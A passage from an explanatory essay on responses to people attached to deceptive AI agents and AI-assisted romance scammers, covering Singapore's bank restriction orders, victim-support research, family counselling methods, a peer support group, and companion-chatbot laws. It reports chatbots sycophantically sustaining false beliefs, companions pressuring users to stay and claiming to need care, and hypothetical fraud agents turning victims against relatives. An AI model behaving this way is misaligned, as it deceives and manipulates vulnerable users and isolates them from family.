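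Even the order that police lifted doesn't prove that the person changed their mind. Someone may no longer be at risk because they have seen through the scam, or because a relative now watches their account. The official figures record only whether police think the person will pay.

The first person to receive an order was a 75-year-old woman who had sent about S$600,000 to a man posing as Elon Musk. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he contacted her on social media, moved the conversation to WhatsApp and used AI to make video calls. For three to four years she sent him S$1,000 to S$5,000 at a time, believing she was helping to save his business. They talked late at night, so her family noticed nothing at first.

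In April 2025, a bank flagged her attempt to transfer S$67,000, and police contacted her family. She would not show them the chats, rejected every explanation, and kept trying to pay from her own accounts and her relatives'. She also planned to cancel her insurance policies and sell her S$2 million flat. The new Act came into force that July, and police issued the order on the 10th.

The order protected what was left of the family's money. One daughter said that without it, her 83-year-old father might not have been able to have heart valve surgery the following January. By law, the order could not have lasted beyond early January. In March, the daughters said their mother still did not believe she had been scammed. She had been diagnosed with psychosis in late 2025, which may help explain why evidence had so little effect on her.

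Her case resembles long attachment to a deceptive AI agent more closely than any case at a bank counter does, although a human scammer seems to have been using AI as a tool. It also shows how much a restriction order leaves to the family. The order did not stop her from messaging the scammer, and one daughter stayed on alert for further transfers even after surgery on her own hand. A scammer who knows that an order ends after 180 days can wait, and waiting would be easier still for an AI agent that can keep up the conversation at very little cost.

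### Beyond the banks

A restriction order cannot block every kind of payment. During the 2025 debate, one member of parliament asked whether the orders could also cover cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies and electronic wallets. Sun replied that the government would start with bank accounts and credit, and might widen the orders later. Singapore's police now report that fraudsters have victims hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person. An order can stop a victim from withdrawing cash, but not from giving away a watch they already own.

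AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities not prevented from* (2026) reports that a second law, passed unanimously on 9 September 2026, gives police new powers over phone companies, online services and cryptocurrency providers as well as banks. It takes effect on a date that the minister chooses. Restriction orders for victims still apply only to banks. The new powers mainly target the accounts that scammers use and "mules", people who lend or sell their accounts to scammers. Goh explained that police would be able to order a company to disable an account if they suspect that someone has used it, or will use it, for a scam. The order can last 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more.

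Restrictions could apply to contact as well as money. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), an order can stop a phone or online account from being used to communicate with particular people. Police could therefore cut off the WhatsApp account of someone posing as Elon Musk without touching the victim's phone. However, the impersonator could write to her again from another account, and forced separation might not weaken her attachment to him.

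None of these powers would have kept Micky Small from driving to the beach. Stopping the harmful act first is most practical when the act is a payment, because a company has to process the payment and can refuse to.

### Autonomy and mistakes

About 90% of respondents to the government's public consultation supported restriction orders. A minority found the power intrusive and wanted more respect for individual autonomy. Two opposition politicians expanded on this objection in parliament, although both supported the bill. Lim (2025), in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, calls the orders a significant intrusion into private transactions. He points out that even experts fall for scams, so police can't always be sure they have found one. He also asks whether an order "simply postpones the inevitable" if the victim is still determined to pay.

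In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) argues from property rights that customers should be able to decide what to do with their own money, even unwisely. She proposes letting people opt out of the orders in person, after compulsory counselling and a 30-day wait.

The government replied that the orders balance autonomy against protection because they are temporary and a last resort. Police must investigate and try to persuade the victim before they issue one, and a senior officer in the police's Commercial Affairs Department must approve it. Once an order reaches its limit, it lapses even if the person is still determined to pay. After that, Sun said, "the responsibility must lie with the individual". The government thus accepts much of the autonomy argument. It also largely concedes Lim's point about postponement, since the state will delay a ruinous decision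 for six months but not prevent it for good.

The case for an opt-out depends on when the customer chooses it. A customer who opts out before meeting any scammer is expressing a considered wish, but if she asks while a fraudster is messaging her every night, staff have no good way of telling whose idea it was. Poa's waiting period would slow down a fraudster but not stop one willing to wait 30 days. Lim's proposals avoid most of this problem because customers would decide in advance. They could opt out, or name a close friend or relative who, instead of the police, could freeze their transactions for up to 30 days. Sun answered that police could already accept an arrangement with a trusted relative, but that the police should keep the final decision.

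The case is weaker on the risk of mistakes. A person under an order can appeal with evidence that the other party is genuine, but the appeal goes to the Commissioner of Police, so the police judge their own orders. The Commissioner's decision is final, and the accounts stay frozen during the appeal. With 18 orders in a year, officers can at least examine each case closely, but the 2026 law lets them disable accounts on suspicion alone, potentially in large numbers. Goh defended the lower threshold as necessary for acting before a scam takes place, and promised an appeal process. When members asked him to publish statistics on the new orders and appeals, he said the government would consider it.

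The more harm an intervention would do if it were mistaken, the more certainty it should require. A mistaken four-day hold might delay the purchase of a car, which is acceptable if one hold in several saves somebody's pension. But a mistaken restriction order could leave a couple asking the police for grocery money for months. It makes sense to allow short holds on fairly weak evidence and to require strong evidence and independent review for longer ones.

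Even a correct order can do harm. Poa warned that an order might push a romance victim into desperation by keeping them from helping someone they love. She wanted police to consider a social worker's views before issuing one. Sun replied that speed was essential because a victim's life savings could be at stake. Victims who need emotional support can ask the investigating officer to put them in touch with a victim care officer, but that means seeking help from the police force that froze their accounts.

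## The case for support without confrontation

Many victim-support workers and peer groups believe that people leave a deceiver once they have worked out the deception for themselves, provided they can admit it without humiliation and have someone to turn to. They think that arguing makes the person defend the deceiver, and that the person may hide the next payment from a relative who keeps arguing. In their view, the helper should stay in touch until the person has doubts, then make it easy to act on them.

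### How victims recognise a fraud

The largest study of that moment is Cross's *I knew it was a scam* (2023). She read 1,015 reports of romance fraud sent to Scamwatch, an Australian reporting website, between July 2018 and July 2019. All the victims had lost money. She identified five kinds of trigger from their own descriptions: a further request for money, something odd about the messages, a check the victim made, something the offender did, and being told by a third party.

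Four of the five triggers start with the offender's behaviour or the victim's own checking, which fits the idea that people reach the conclusion themselves. Rachel Elwell, for example, checked by visiting her supposed partner's home. The fifth trigger is a warning from someone else, so some people do stop believing because somebody told them, but the list doesn't show how often that happened.

The sample also leaves out people who never recognised the fraud, and people who heeded a warning before their first payment and so had no loss to report. The triggers may also be connected. A woman who ignored her brother's warning in March and noticed a contradiction in June might report only the contradiction, even if his warning had prompted her to look.

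In research on everyday lies, outsiders play a larger role. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that asked people how they had discovered a lie. Third-party information accounted for 32% of discoveries, physical evidence for 18% and unprompted confessions for 8%. People caught only 14.9% of the lies as the lies were being told, and about 40% took more than a week to come out. Information from other people therefore matters a good deal, but it often comes late.

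Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 Dutch adults and found that people who had escaped a fraud seldom needed help to do so. Of 958 such near victims, 69% had recognised the fraud, and 5.5% had contacted someone else. This favours general warnings for people who are not yet involved. The survey covered 11 types of fraud, including fake web shops and phishing, and most of these require no relationship.

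Cross's reports are closer to the case of a deceptive AI agent because the victims believed they were in a relationship. But a further request for money can raise suspicion only if the deceiver wants money. Micky Small's ChatGPT never asked her for any, and she became suspicious only after a supposed soulmate missed two appointments.

### Blame and shame

*Why we need to do more for the victims of online fraud* (Cross, 2016) describes an earlier project in which Cross and a colleague interviewed 80 Australians who had each lost at least A$10,000 to fraud. The participants were shocked to hear that there were 79 others. Many of the victims Cross has met over the years had never been able to talk about the fraud before. Police, agencies, friends and relatives had often blamed victims or made light of what had happened, and she argues for talking about fraud without judgement.

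Confusion about whether they were defrauded and embarrassment also keep people from reporting fraud, according to *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries*. In an Australian survey described in Information Age's *Nearly half of Australians fall victim to cybercrime*, victims most often got help from family and friends, and over a quarter had asked nobody about their most recent incident. A friend or relative's first reaction may therefore matter more than anything an agency does later. On an episode of the Podcast on Crimes Against Women, an advocate named Anna says the most damaging part is often the disbelief victims meet from friends, banks or police after the fraud is exposed.

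Shame helps a deceiver because someone who expects her family to call her stupid has a reason to keep the conversations secret, and the agent may then be the only one she can talk to about her doubts. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is testimony. Cross did not compare victims whose families blamed them with victims whose families didn't, so we can't tell from her interviews how much sooner victims would have detached from the deceiver if their families had been kinder.

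Families may also misjudge what the person has lost. *Romance Scams*, an article about a possible treatment for victims, summarises interviews in which most victims were more upset about losing the relationship than the money. Most also struggled to separate the criminal from the invented partner, even after learning who the criminal was. A relative who treats the exposure purely as good news overlooks the person's grief.

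### What victim services offer

IDCARE is a charity that supports victims of identity theft and cybercrime in Australia and New Zealand. Its case managers help people secure their accounts and devices and work out what to do next. The service is free to victims, and more than 2,000 large organisations refer people to it, according to IDCARE's *ID Care Submission* to the Australian government. About four in five clients are referred, so most have already dealt with a bank, police officer or agency that thought they needed help.

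Victim Support, a charity in England and Wales, offers emotional and practical help by phone and online, including to people who have not gone to the police. In the United States, AARP runs free online groups called ReST, in which trained facilitators help people talk through the emotional effects of a fraud. These services mainly help people who know or suspect that someone has deceived them. While a fraud is still going on, the caller may well be a worried relative, and staff can advise them on protecting accounts and keeping the victim talking.

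Only one evaluation seems to have looked at whether such a service changes what happens to victims. In that study, by Victoria Police in Australia, IDCARE's clients were significantly less likely to fall victim to cybercrime again. IDCARE's announcement doesn't give the effect size or describe the comparison group. People who accept help may already be more cautious than those who refuse it, and that alone could produce such a difference. Revictimisation is also only close to the fourth part of detachment, because being hacked by a stranger is different from going back to the same deceiver.

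The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), an American non-profit, reports that nearly 68% of identity-crime victims who had not contacted it had seriously considered self-harm, compared with 14% of those it had supported. However, the two groups were not randomly assigned. For its main survey, the ITRC emailed a sample of the 4,122 people who had asked it for help in the year to July 2025, and 4% replied, which is at most 165 people. If the 14% figure comes from that survey, the clients who answered may have been the ones who were coping best.

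The British evidence on support comes from the Home Office's *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime*, which reports the effects of these crimes and how victims felt about the help they received. Their feelings matter because people avoid services that humiliate them, but a victim who is grateful for the help can still go back to the fraudster. AARP's groups do not appear to have had an outcome evaluation either.

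Recovery scams give people a practical reason to stay in touch with a service after they leave. In these scams, someone posing as a lawyer, investigator or police officer offers to get the lost money back for a fee. Criminals sell lists of people who have already paid, so the caller may know how much the victim lost and to whom. The offer is tempting because it promises to undo the mistake before the family finds out. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Scam and fraud victims the most vulnerable as cybercriminals revictimise Australians* reports that 42.1% of cybercrime victims experienced two or more types within a year, and that fraud victims were the most exposed. This figure doesn't count recovery scams separately. A criminal's AI agent would be well placed to pose as the lawyer, because it could keep everything the victim ever told it. A victim who can ring a case manager before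 paying has some protection.

### Methods for families

Motivational interviewing is a way of talking to people who are ambivalent about changing. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for problem drinking. A counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what the person seems to mean, and draws out the person's own reasons for change. The counsellor avoids arguing for change, because an ambivalent person tends to respond by arguing against it.

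Suppose a man believes he is engaged to a nurse he has never met. If his sister told him that the nurse doesn't exist, he would argue that she does. His sister could instead ask what he hopes the next year will look like, or what has worried him about the relationship so far. If he says it's odd that the nurse always cancels her visits, his sister can ask him to say more and let him draw his own conclusion.

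Motivational interviewing has a modest effect on addiction. *Motivational Interviewing for Substance Use Reduction* (Schwenker et al., 2023) combined 93 trials with 22,776 participants. Compared with no treatment, the method reduced substance use by about half a standard deviation immediately afterwards, but by only about an eighth of a standard deviation a year or more later. It did little or no better than other active treatments. Trained practitioners delivered the sessions in these trials, and a frightened relative would probably do it less well, though they would have more opportunities to try.

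The second method, Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), trains the relatives. They learn what tends to come before a drinking bout, how to make requests without accusation, and how to reward sobriety with company and shared activities. When the person drinks, the relatives withdraw those rewards and stop covering up the consequences. They also learn to look after their own safety and to suggest treatment when the person is likely to accept it.

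Miller, Meyers and Tonigan (1999) compared CRAFT with two alternatives in *Engaging the Unmotivated in Treatment for Alcohol Problems*. They randomly assigned one of the three approaches to each of 130 relatives and friends of drinkers who were refusing treatment. CRAFT got 64% of the drinkers into treatment. Preparing the family for a confrontational meeting got 30% into treatment, and encouraging relatives to join Al-Anon, a mutual-help group for drinkers' families, got 13%. The comparison with Al-Anon is a little unfair, because the group does not aim to get the drinker into treatment.

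The trial's overall result appears to favor avoiding confrontation, but 70% of the families who prepared for a meeting never held one. Of those who did, three quarters succeeded. These families may have had more receptive drinkers, so the trial doesn't show that confrontation works better. In this trial, confrontation failed largely because families could not face it, and much less often because the drinker walked out.

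In a 2002 trial by Meyers and colleagues with 90 relatives of drug users, 59% of the users entered treatment when their relatives received CRAFT, and 77% did when the relatives also received follow-up sessions. When relatives were instead encouraged to join mutual-help groups, 29% of the users entered treatment. Meyers helped develop CRAFT, so independent trials would carry more weight.

These results transfer only in part to a deceptive AI agent. A drinker knows that he drinks and disputes only whether it is a problem, but the man with the nurse disputes a fact. The trials also measured entry into treatment, and there is no established treatment for attachment to a deceptive agent. Unlike alcohol, the agent can tell him that his sister is jealous. If she withdraws her company after he sends a payment, the agent can offer more of its own, and her withdrawal may seem to confirm what it has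 told him about his family. CRAFT's rule of allowing natural consequences is also dangerous here, because he may lose his house to a romance fraud.

The conversational parts of both methods are still worth using. They have little downside and keep the relationship open, which will matter if he begins to doubt. They probably suit someone like Small, who repeatedly asked whether her soulmate was real, better than someone with a fixed delusion and no doubts to draw out. Exit counselling, a planned and voluntary conversation with a member of a coercive group, depends on similar doubts.

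Clinicians give relatives similar advice. In 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, mental health experts recommend first recognising that someone needs help and then approaching them with "careful compassion". This doesn't always work. In the same article, a man called David was looking over a friend's broken code and raised a good open question with him about how the friend could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying, but the friend continued to treat his breakthrough in physics as obvious.

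John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS News that resetting a chatbot's memory makes its replies less personal and can reduce the risk of attachment. He also said that people who start to think a chatbot is sentient should take a break. A relative could suggest a reset as a smaller step than giving up the chatbot. This works only if the user controls the chatbot's memory, and the victim of a fraudster's agent does not.

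Small now offers relatives a free email course. In *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral*, she warns that shaming people and telling them to "just stop" both backfire. Her advice comes from her experience as a former believer and as a moderator of a support group, but no trial has tested it.

### The Human Line Project

That group belongs to the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a young business owner in Quebec, founded the project in 2025 after a relative came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient and spent weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson looked for help, found almost none, and began writing to people on Reddit who had described similar experiences. He messaged about 25 people in the first week, and the ten who replied described six deaths or hospitalisations, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

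The group meets on Discord, a chat platform. At first it was easy to join, and several people in crisis posted long, often AI-written accounts of their discoveries. Harrison Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that moderators now meet applicants by video call before admitting them. New members write an introduction explaining why they have come. They can then read everyone else's, and many are struck by how similar the stories are.

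Relatives have their own channels because people who have recently stopped believing often want to talk at length about their delusions, sometimes still with reverence for the chatbot. This can be painful for someone whose wife has left home over similar beliefs. Both groups join a weekly call, where former believers hear how a loved one's absence affected other families.

The group also tries to replace some of what the chatbot provided. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, members are online at all hours so that someone who feels drawn to the chatbot at three in the morning can write to a person instead. The group also holds four video meetings a week. Supporters use LEAP (listen, empathise, agree where possible, and become a partner), a method for talking to people with psychosis. One member, James, told NPR he values that people, unlike a chatbot,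 disagree with him and take time to reply.

James had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He was still planning the rescue when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. A few paragraphs in, James realised that the same thing had happened to him. Chad Nicholls, who was building a therapeutic chatbot, had a similar shock when he saw Brooks on television. Neither man had to defend himself, because the story was about somebody else.

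Both men joined the group after this happened. Small's belief also ended at the bookstore, not in the group. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how the group helps people avoid relapse than of how it helps them stop believing. However, moderators say they have pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown. Some newcomers who only half doubted their chatbot have gone back to it, then returned to the group within days, after moderators wrote to say they were still welcome.

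Brisson and Brooks acknowledge that they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Religious and conspiratorial beliefs are harder to shift than claims about mathematics, which people can test. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that he hears from as many people who insist he was right all along as from people like Nicholls. "Dex", a founding member whose wife believes she communicates with spirits through ChatGPT, has given up hope of reaching her and now helps other families.

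The project's own records don't show how many people recover. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the project had received from affected people and their relatives or friends. Eight mentioned recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms. Most of the others mentioned neither, so eight out of 185 is not a recovery rate. Nobody verified the reports, and the clinicians who coded them often disagreed about whether a report described recovery.

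Support depends on relationships that people in the reports had often lost. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of the reports and the breakdown of a relationship in 33%. By the time a relative learns to listen, the person may have cut off contact. A peer group can fill some of this gap, but Human Line is small. Its reported membership ranges from about 200 to 400, and The Hustle reports that about 20 people a week attend the group's meetings. Brisson pays for it himself and expects his money to last about another year and a half.

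Users also take longer to leave an agent than to stop believing in it. Brisson's uncle now understands that the companion he called AlisS was not sentient, but he still feels ashamed and empty, and Brisson thinks he partly wishes it had been real.

### Patience and mounting losses

The obvious objection to waiting for doubts to appear is that losses can grow in the meantime, and the family bears them, not the people who advised it to wait. Elwell lost £113,000 in about three months. Of the 185 reports to Human Line, four described a suicide, and in the 84 that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months.

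Supporters can answer that someone can be patient about a belief and still act quickly to stop a payment. A daughter can ask the bank to watch her father's account without arguing with him about whether the nurse exists. The bank can then refuse the payment, so she doesn't have to and can be kind to him about it. If he is suicidal or has stopped sleeping and eating, she should get urgent medical help whatever he thinks of the chatbot.

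The two approaches can still conflict. A father who discovers that his daughter rang the bank without telling him may stop confiding in her, so it is usually better to tell him, even if it causes a quarrel. He may also move his payments where she can't see them. *Combating romance fraud*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that some victims had begun paying from accounts at other firms or had opened new ones. Families often need to act before they have won any trust, and nobody has tested which order works best.

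The case for support without confrontation is strongest for helping people who have begun to doubt, and for keeping them from going back. This approach offers much less to someone who has no doubts, especially when there is no payment that others could block. Dex could not block his wife's conversations with the spirits, and however patiently he listened, he could not influence what ChatGPT told her.

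## The case for changing or removing the AI

OpenAI can change what ChatGPT writes to Dex's wife, but Dex can't. People who want to change or remove the AI base their case on this difference and on the number of users involved. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. Helpers who work with one person at a time will never reach most of them, while a single update can change all of a chatbot's conversations at once. Supporters of this view conclude that whoever builds, hosts or deploys the agent has the duty to act.

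California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in September 2026 when he signed 13 laws to protect children online. He said parents "can't compete with the engineering" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The argument applies to husbands as much as to parents.

### What a provider can change

A less sycophantic ChatGPT could have told Micky Small the truth the first time she asked whether her soulmate was real. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model could offer several perspectives, or ask questions that help users reason, instead of immediately validating them. Asking questions is similar to motivational interviewing, except that the agent drawing out the user's doubts would be the one that caused the false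 belief.

An AI's behavior is harder to correct in a conversation that has already gone wrong, because each new reply depends on the earlier messages. In late 2025, Anthropic gave its newest models real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and the new models changed course in fewer than half. A new model that is given Solara's messages may keep writing as Solara.

Providers can also stop a companion from claiming feelings or needs, which would give users less reason to feel guilty about leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew that the companion was "an AI, a program, a machine" but still worried about what would happen to it, and the companion had told the user that it would be alone. The effect on someone who already believes such claims is harder to predict. James, who wanted to free ChatGPT from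 OpenAI, might have taken a sudden denial of sentience as proof that the company had silenced it. A smaller change is to have the companion say goodbye when the user does, so that leaving takes less effort.

Limiting memory would affect the persona itself. Solara depended on ChatGPT keeping track of a story about past lives, a soulmate and two appointments. If each conversation had started without any memory of the last, Small would have been talking to an ordinary chatbot each time. But users who love a companion would suddenly lose it, and people who use a chatbot for work would have to explain their projects again in every conversation.

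A provider could limit intervention to users who show signs of dependence, but such users are rare, so false alarms would be common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 0.15% of users whom OpenAI counts as strongly attached, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 attached ones and flag almost 10,000 others, so about one flag in eight would be correct. That error rate is tolerable if a flag leads to a less flattering reply, but much less so if it leads to a message to a family member.

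In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Zhang Jiyu, a law and technology scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, proposes supportive replies for general risks and alerts to designated contacts in more serious cases. A contact the user chose before the trouble began has the same advantage as the trusted friend in Lim's proposal for bank accounts. But the user could later remove the contact, perhaps at the chatbot's suggestion.

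Removing the agent ends contact with it whatever the user believes, though some users will grieve. Knox and colleagues draw on the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s, for a gentler ending. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset the children who owned them, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left. An AI companion could also leave with a happy story. This might spare the user some distress, but it would confirm the false belief that the companion had a life elsewhere.

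The trial of warm and cool AIs by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing any of these changes. Its results support designing chatbots so that strong attachments don't form. But the researchers didn't turn a warm AI cold after participants had grown attached to it, as an update would for a user like Small.

### What companies have done

Besides retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that it estimated, in its 2025 report on sensitive conversations, had cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. OpenAI judged the replies by its own standards, and the figure doesn't measure whether users became less attached or switched to another chatbot.

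Character.AI made a more drastic change in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. In China, the AI services Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced around July 2026 that they were suspending their AI agent features, according to Xinhua. Researchers could treat a suspension like this as a large natural experiment, but they would learn little from it unless someone followed the users afterwards.

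### What the law requires

California, New York and China all regulate AI companions, but they differ in how much they do for adults.

| Law | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (now) | Notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | Notice, plus a reminder every three hours |
| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | As now | Periodic notices; limits on flattery, claims of sentience, memory and time |
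| New York, reminder rule (now) | Reminder at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Same as adults |
| New York, S9051B (from January 2027) | As now, if the company has checked their age | Ban on flattery, claims of emotion and reuse of older personal details |
| China (since July 2026) | Reminder after two hours; pop-up at signs of dependence; ban on excessive flattery | Also a ban on AI romantic partners and virtual relatives |

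SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. It also requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

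SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling children that it is sentient, discouraging them from taking breaks, or asking them to spend money to keep the relationship going. By default, the chatbot won't remember earlier conversations, and children can use it for at most two hours a day. GovBuddy's text of *SB 1119* (2026) also deletes SB 243's separate duties towards children, including the three-hour reminder, without giving a date for the deletion. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, so children there may have neither set of protections for the first half of 2027.

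New York has required reminders for all users since November 2025. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the operator must state that the user is "not communicating with a human". The state's new law for children goes much further. It bans 12 categories of features, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). For example, a chatbot may not encourage secrecy or isolation, or use personal matters it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

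Both states' protections for children also cover some adults. In New York, a company must check a user's age before offering the banned features. In California, an operator that doesn't determine users' ages must treat them all largely as children. An adult who is becoming attached to a chatbot could therefore have a safer version until she proves her age.

It isn't yet clear how much ordinary conversation New York's law forbids. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, who finds several of the law's categories broadly worded or undefined and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, telling a nervous 16-year-old that her essay is good could be flattery or an accurate assessment.

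Besides keeping adult users informed, China's rules ban providers from excessively pleasing them, fostering dependence at the expense of their real relationships, or manipulating them emotionally into unreasonable decisions, as 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. The ban on emotional manipulation is the most relevant here, since it could cover an agent that persuades someone to empty a savings account.

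However, the rules apply only to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants and educational tools that don't offer it. Small was outlining screenplays when Solara appeared, so a Chinese regulator looking at her case would have to decide when a writing tool had become a companion.

### The argument over reminders

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people may know they are talking to an AI and still begin to treat it as human. He says that reminding them it is an AI interrupts this before an attachment develops. If he is right, a reminder can be useful even if it contains nothing new.

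Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Many users choose a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Telling an isolated person that their only source of comfort isn't a person may make them feel more alone, and could be dangerous for someone already in despair. This is a prediction rather than a trial result, but laws with a fixed timer don't account for the risk. They require a reminder after two or three hours of continuous use, when a lonely user may have nobody else awake to talk to.

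The evidence that reminders help is also weak. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable effect from a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, though their participants were not attached to the chatbot. The Replika user whom Knox and colleagues quote had already accepted all the information a reminder would contain.

A reminder can also be true without correcting the deception. Small knew she was talking to ChatGPT, but believed that a human soulmate was waiting for her on a beach. A notice that ChatGPT wasn't human would not have contradicted that belief. The same notice might even have reassured Chad Nicholls, who saw no reason for an AI to lie.

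Reminders make more sense for people who are confused about what they are talking to. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar in Beijing, told Xinhua that systems should issue one when users start to confuse virtual bonds with real relationships, and that these users should be encouraged to talk to friends and family. China's pop-ups, which respond to signs of dependence, fit this advice better than reminders on a timer. For someone who has lost touch with friends and family, the message could include a way to reach other people, such as a peer group that is online at night.

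### When attachment is profitable

A company that earns more when users stay has a reason to do as little as the law allows. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into talking longer, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call these "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

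The chats don't show why the companions wrote what they did. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might beg a user to stay even if nobody at the company planned it. Knox and colleagues treat training data and commercial incentives as separate possible causes. Their clear example of commercial incentives is XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users, which its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. They also distinguish what a user wants now from what the user wants on reflection. Selling a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit satisfies only what that person wants now, and so does a companion that is always available to a man who wishes he could stop talking to it.

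Another problem with a voluntary approach is that a company that makes its chatbot more honest could lose users to one that doesn't, since many users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. There is therefore a stronger case for a rule that binds all companies than for relying on good intentions. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, which will also bind its competitors. But until 2032 the law exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million, which may include many specialised companion apps, from its independent audits.

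Regulators have changed a business of this kind before. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group, a dating company, used notifications such as "someone likes you" to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission then secured a permanent order that restricted the company's deceptive advertising and made subscriptions easier to cancel. Lawsuits can also make it expensive for companies to encourage users' attachment. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

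China prohibits AI providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). A regulator would struggle to prove such a goal from chat logs alone. Internal documents showing which metrics the company tries to raise would be better evidence.

Restricting AI companions that people choose freely also has a downside. Chen and Hiniker cite studies in which companions reduced loneliness, and an adult who knows what Replika is and enjoys talking to it isn't being deceived in any way that requires intervention. This is a good reason to target false claims and pressure to stay before restricting companionship.

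### Moving the persona elsewhere

A user who dislikes the changes can recreate the companion on another service. To the user, a persona is largely a name, a manner of speaking and a shared history, all of which can be written down. Someone could paste old conversations into a different chatbot and ask it to continue as Solara. China's rules make this easier by giving users the right to copy their chat histories. This is a sensible privacy right, and the copies could also help a relative or counsellor understand what happened.

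The copy would probably sound different, and some users would reject it, but the carry-over of feelings that Hwang and colleagues observed suggests that others would accept it quickly. The user may not even need a company, because developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a companion at home, where no provider can limit its memory or retire it. James had already bought a computer to rescue ChatGPT.

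A provider with stricter safeguards than its competitors may drive its most attached users, who most need help, to a less careful one. Safeguards are still useful, because most people won't go to the trouble of switching, and those who are only weakly attached have little reason to.

### Hosts, payment companies and messaging services

A fraudster has no interest in making his agent safer. If he uses a commercial chatbot, its provider can close his account. If he runs an open-weight model, he can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't switch off his copy. Neither Adam's Law nor a better version of ChatGPT would help the man with the nurse.

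The fraudster still depends on other companies. He may rent the computers that run the agent, he has to reach his victims through a dating app or messaging service, and he needs a way to receive their money. A hosting company can shut down his servers once it learns what they are for. Payment companies can refuse to handle transfers to his accounts or stop processing subscriptions for a companion app that ignores the law. Singapore's new law on scams will require some of these companies to act in certain cases.

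Some messaging companies already look for fraudsters. Chen and Hiniker describe a Facebook Messenger feature that warns users when a conversation with a new contact resembles a scam, explains the risk and suggests blocking the account. They present it as a response to regulation, citing Britain's Online Fraud Charter of 2023, but the charter is a voluntary agreement between the government and technology companies.

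A warning about new contacts comes too late for a man who has been writing to his nurse for eight months. A messaging company could help him more by acting on reports from other victims. The same account, or others run from the same devices, may be courting dozens of people. When one of them reports it, the company can close the accounts and tell everyone who was writing to them, without reading anyone's messages. This gives the company some of the reach that supporters of changing the AI want from a chatbot's maker.

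Closing an account still leaves the man waiting for the nurse to write. If he gave her his email address months ago, she can find him again without the messaging service.

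## Why do warnings fail once someone is attached?

The man with the nurse may keep writing to her after his bank has held a payment, his sister has told him the nurse doesn't exist and a dating app has closed the nurse's account. There are two main explanations. He may have considered the warnings and, given everything else he believes, decided they are wrong. Or he may stay, even when he half suspects the truth, because accepting it would mean losing his fiancée. Both can be true of the same man, but he needs better evidence in the first case and something that makes the loss smaller in the second.

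### Discrediting a warning before it arrives

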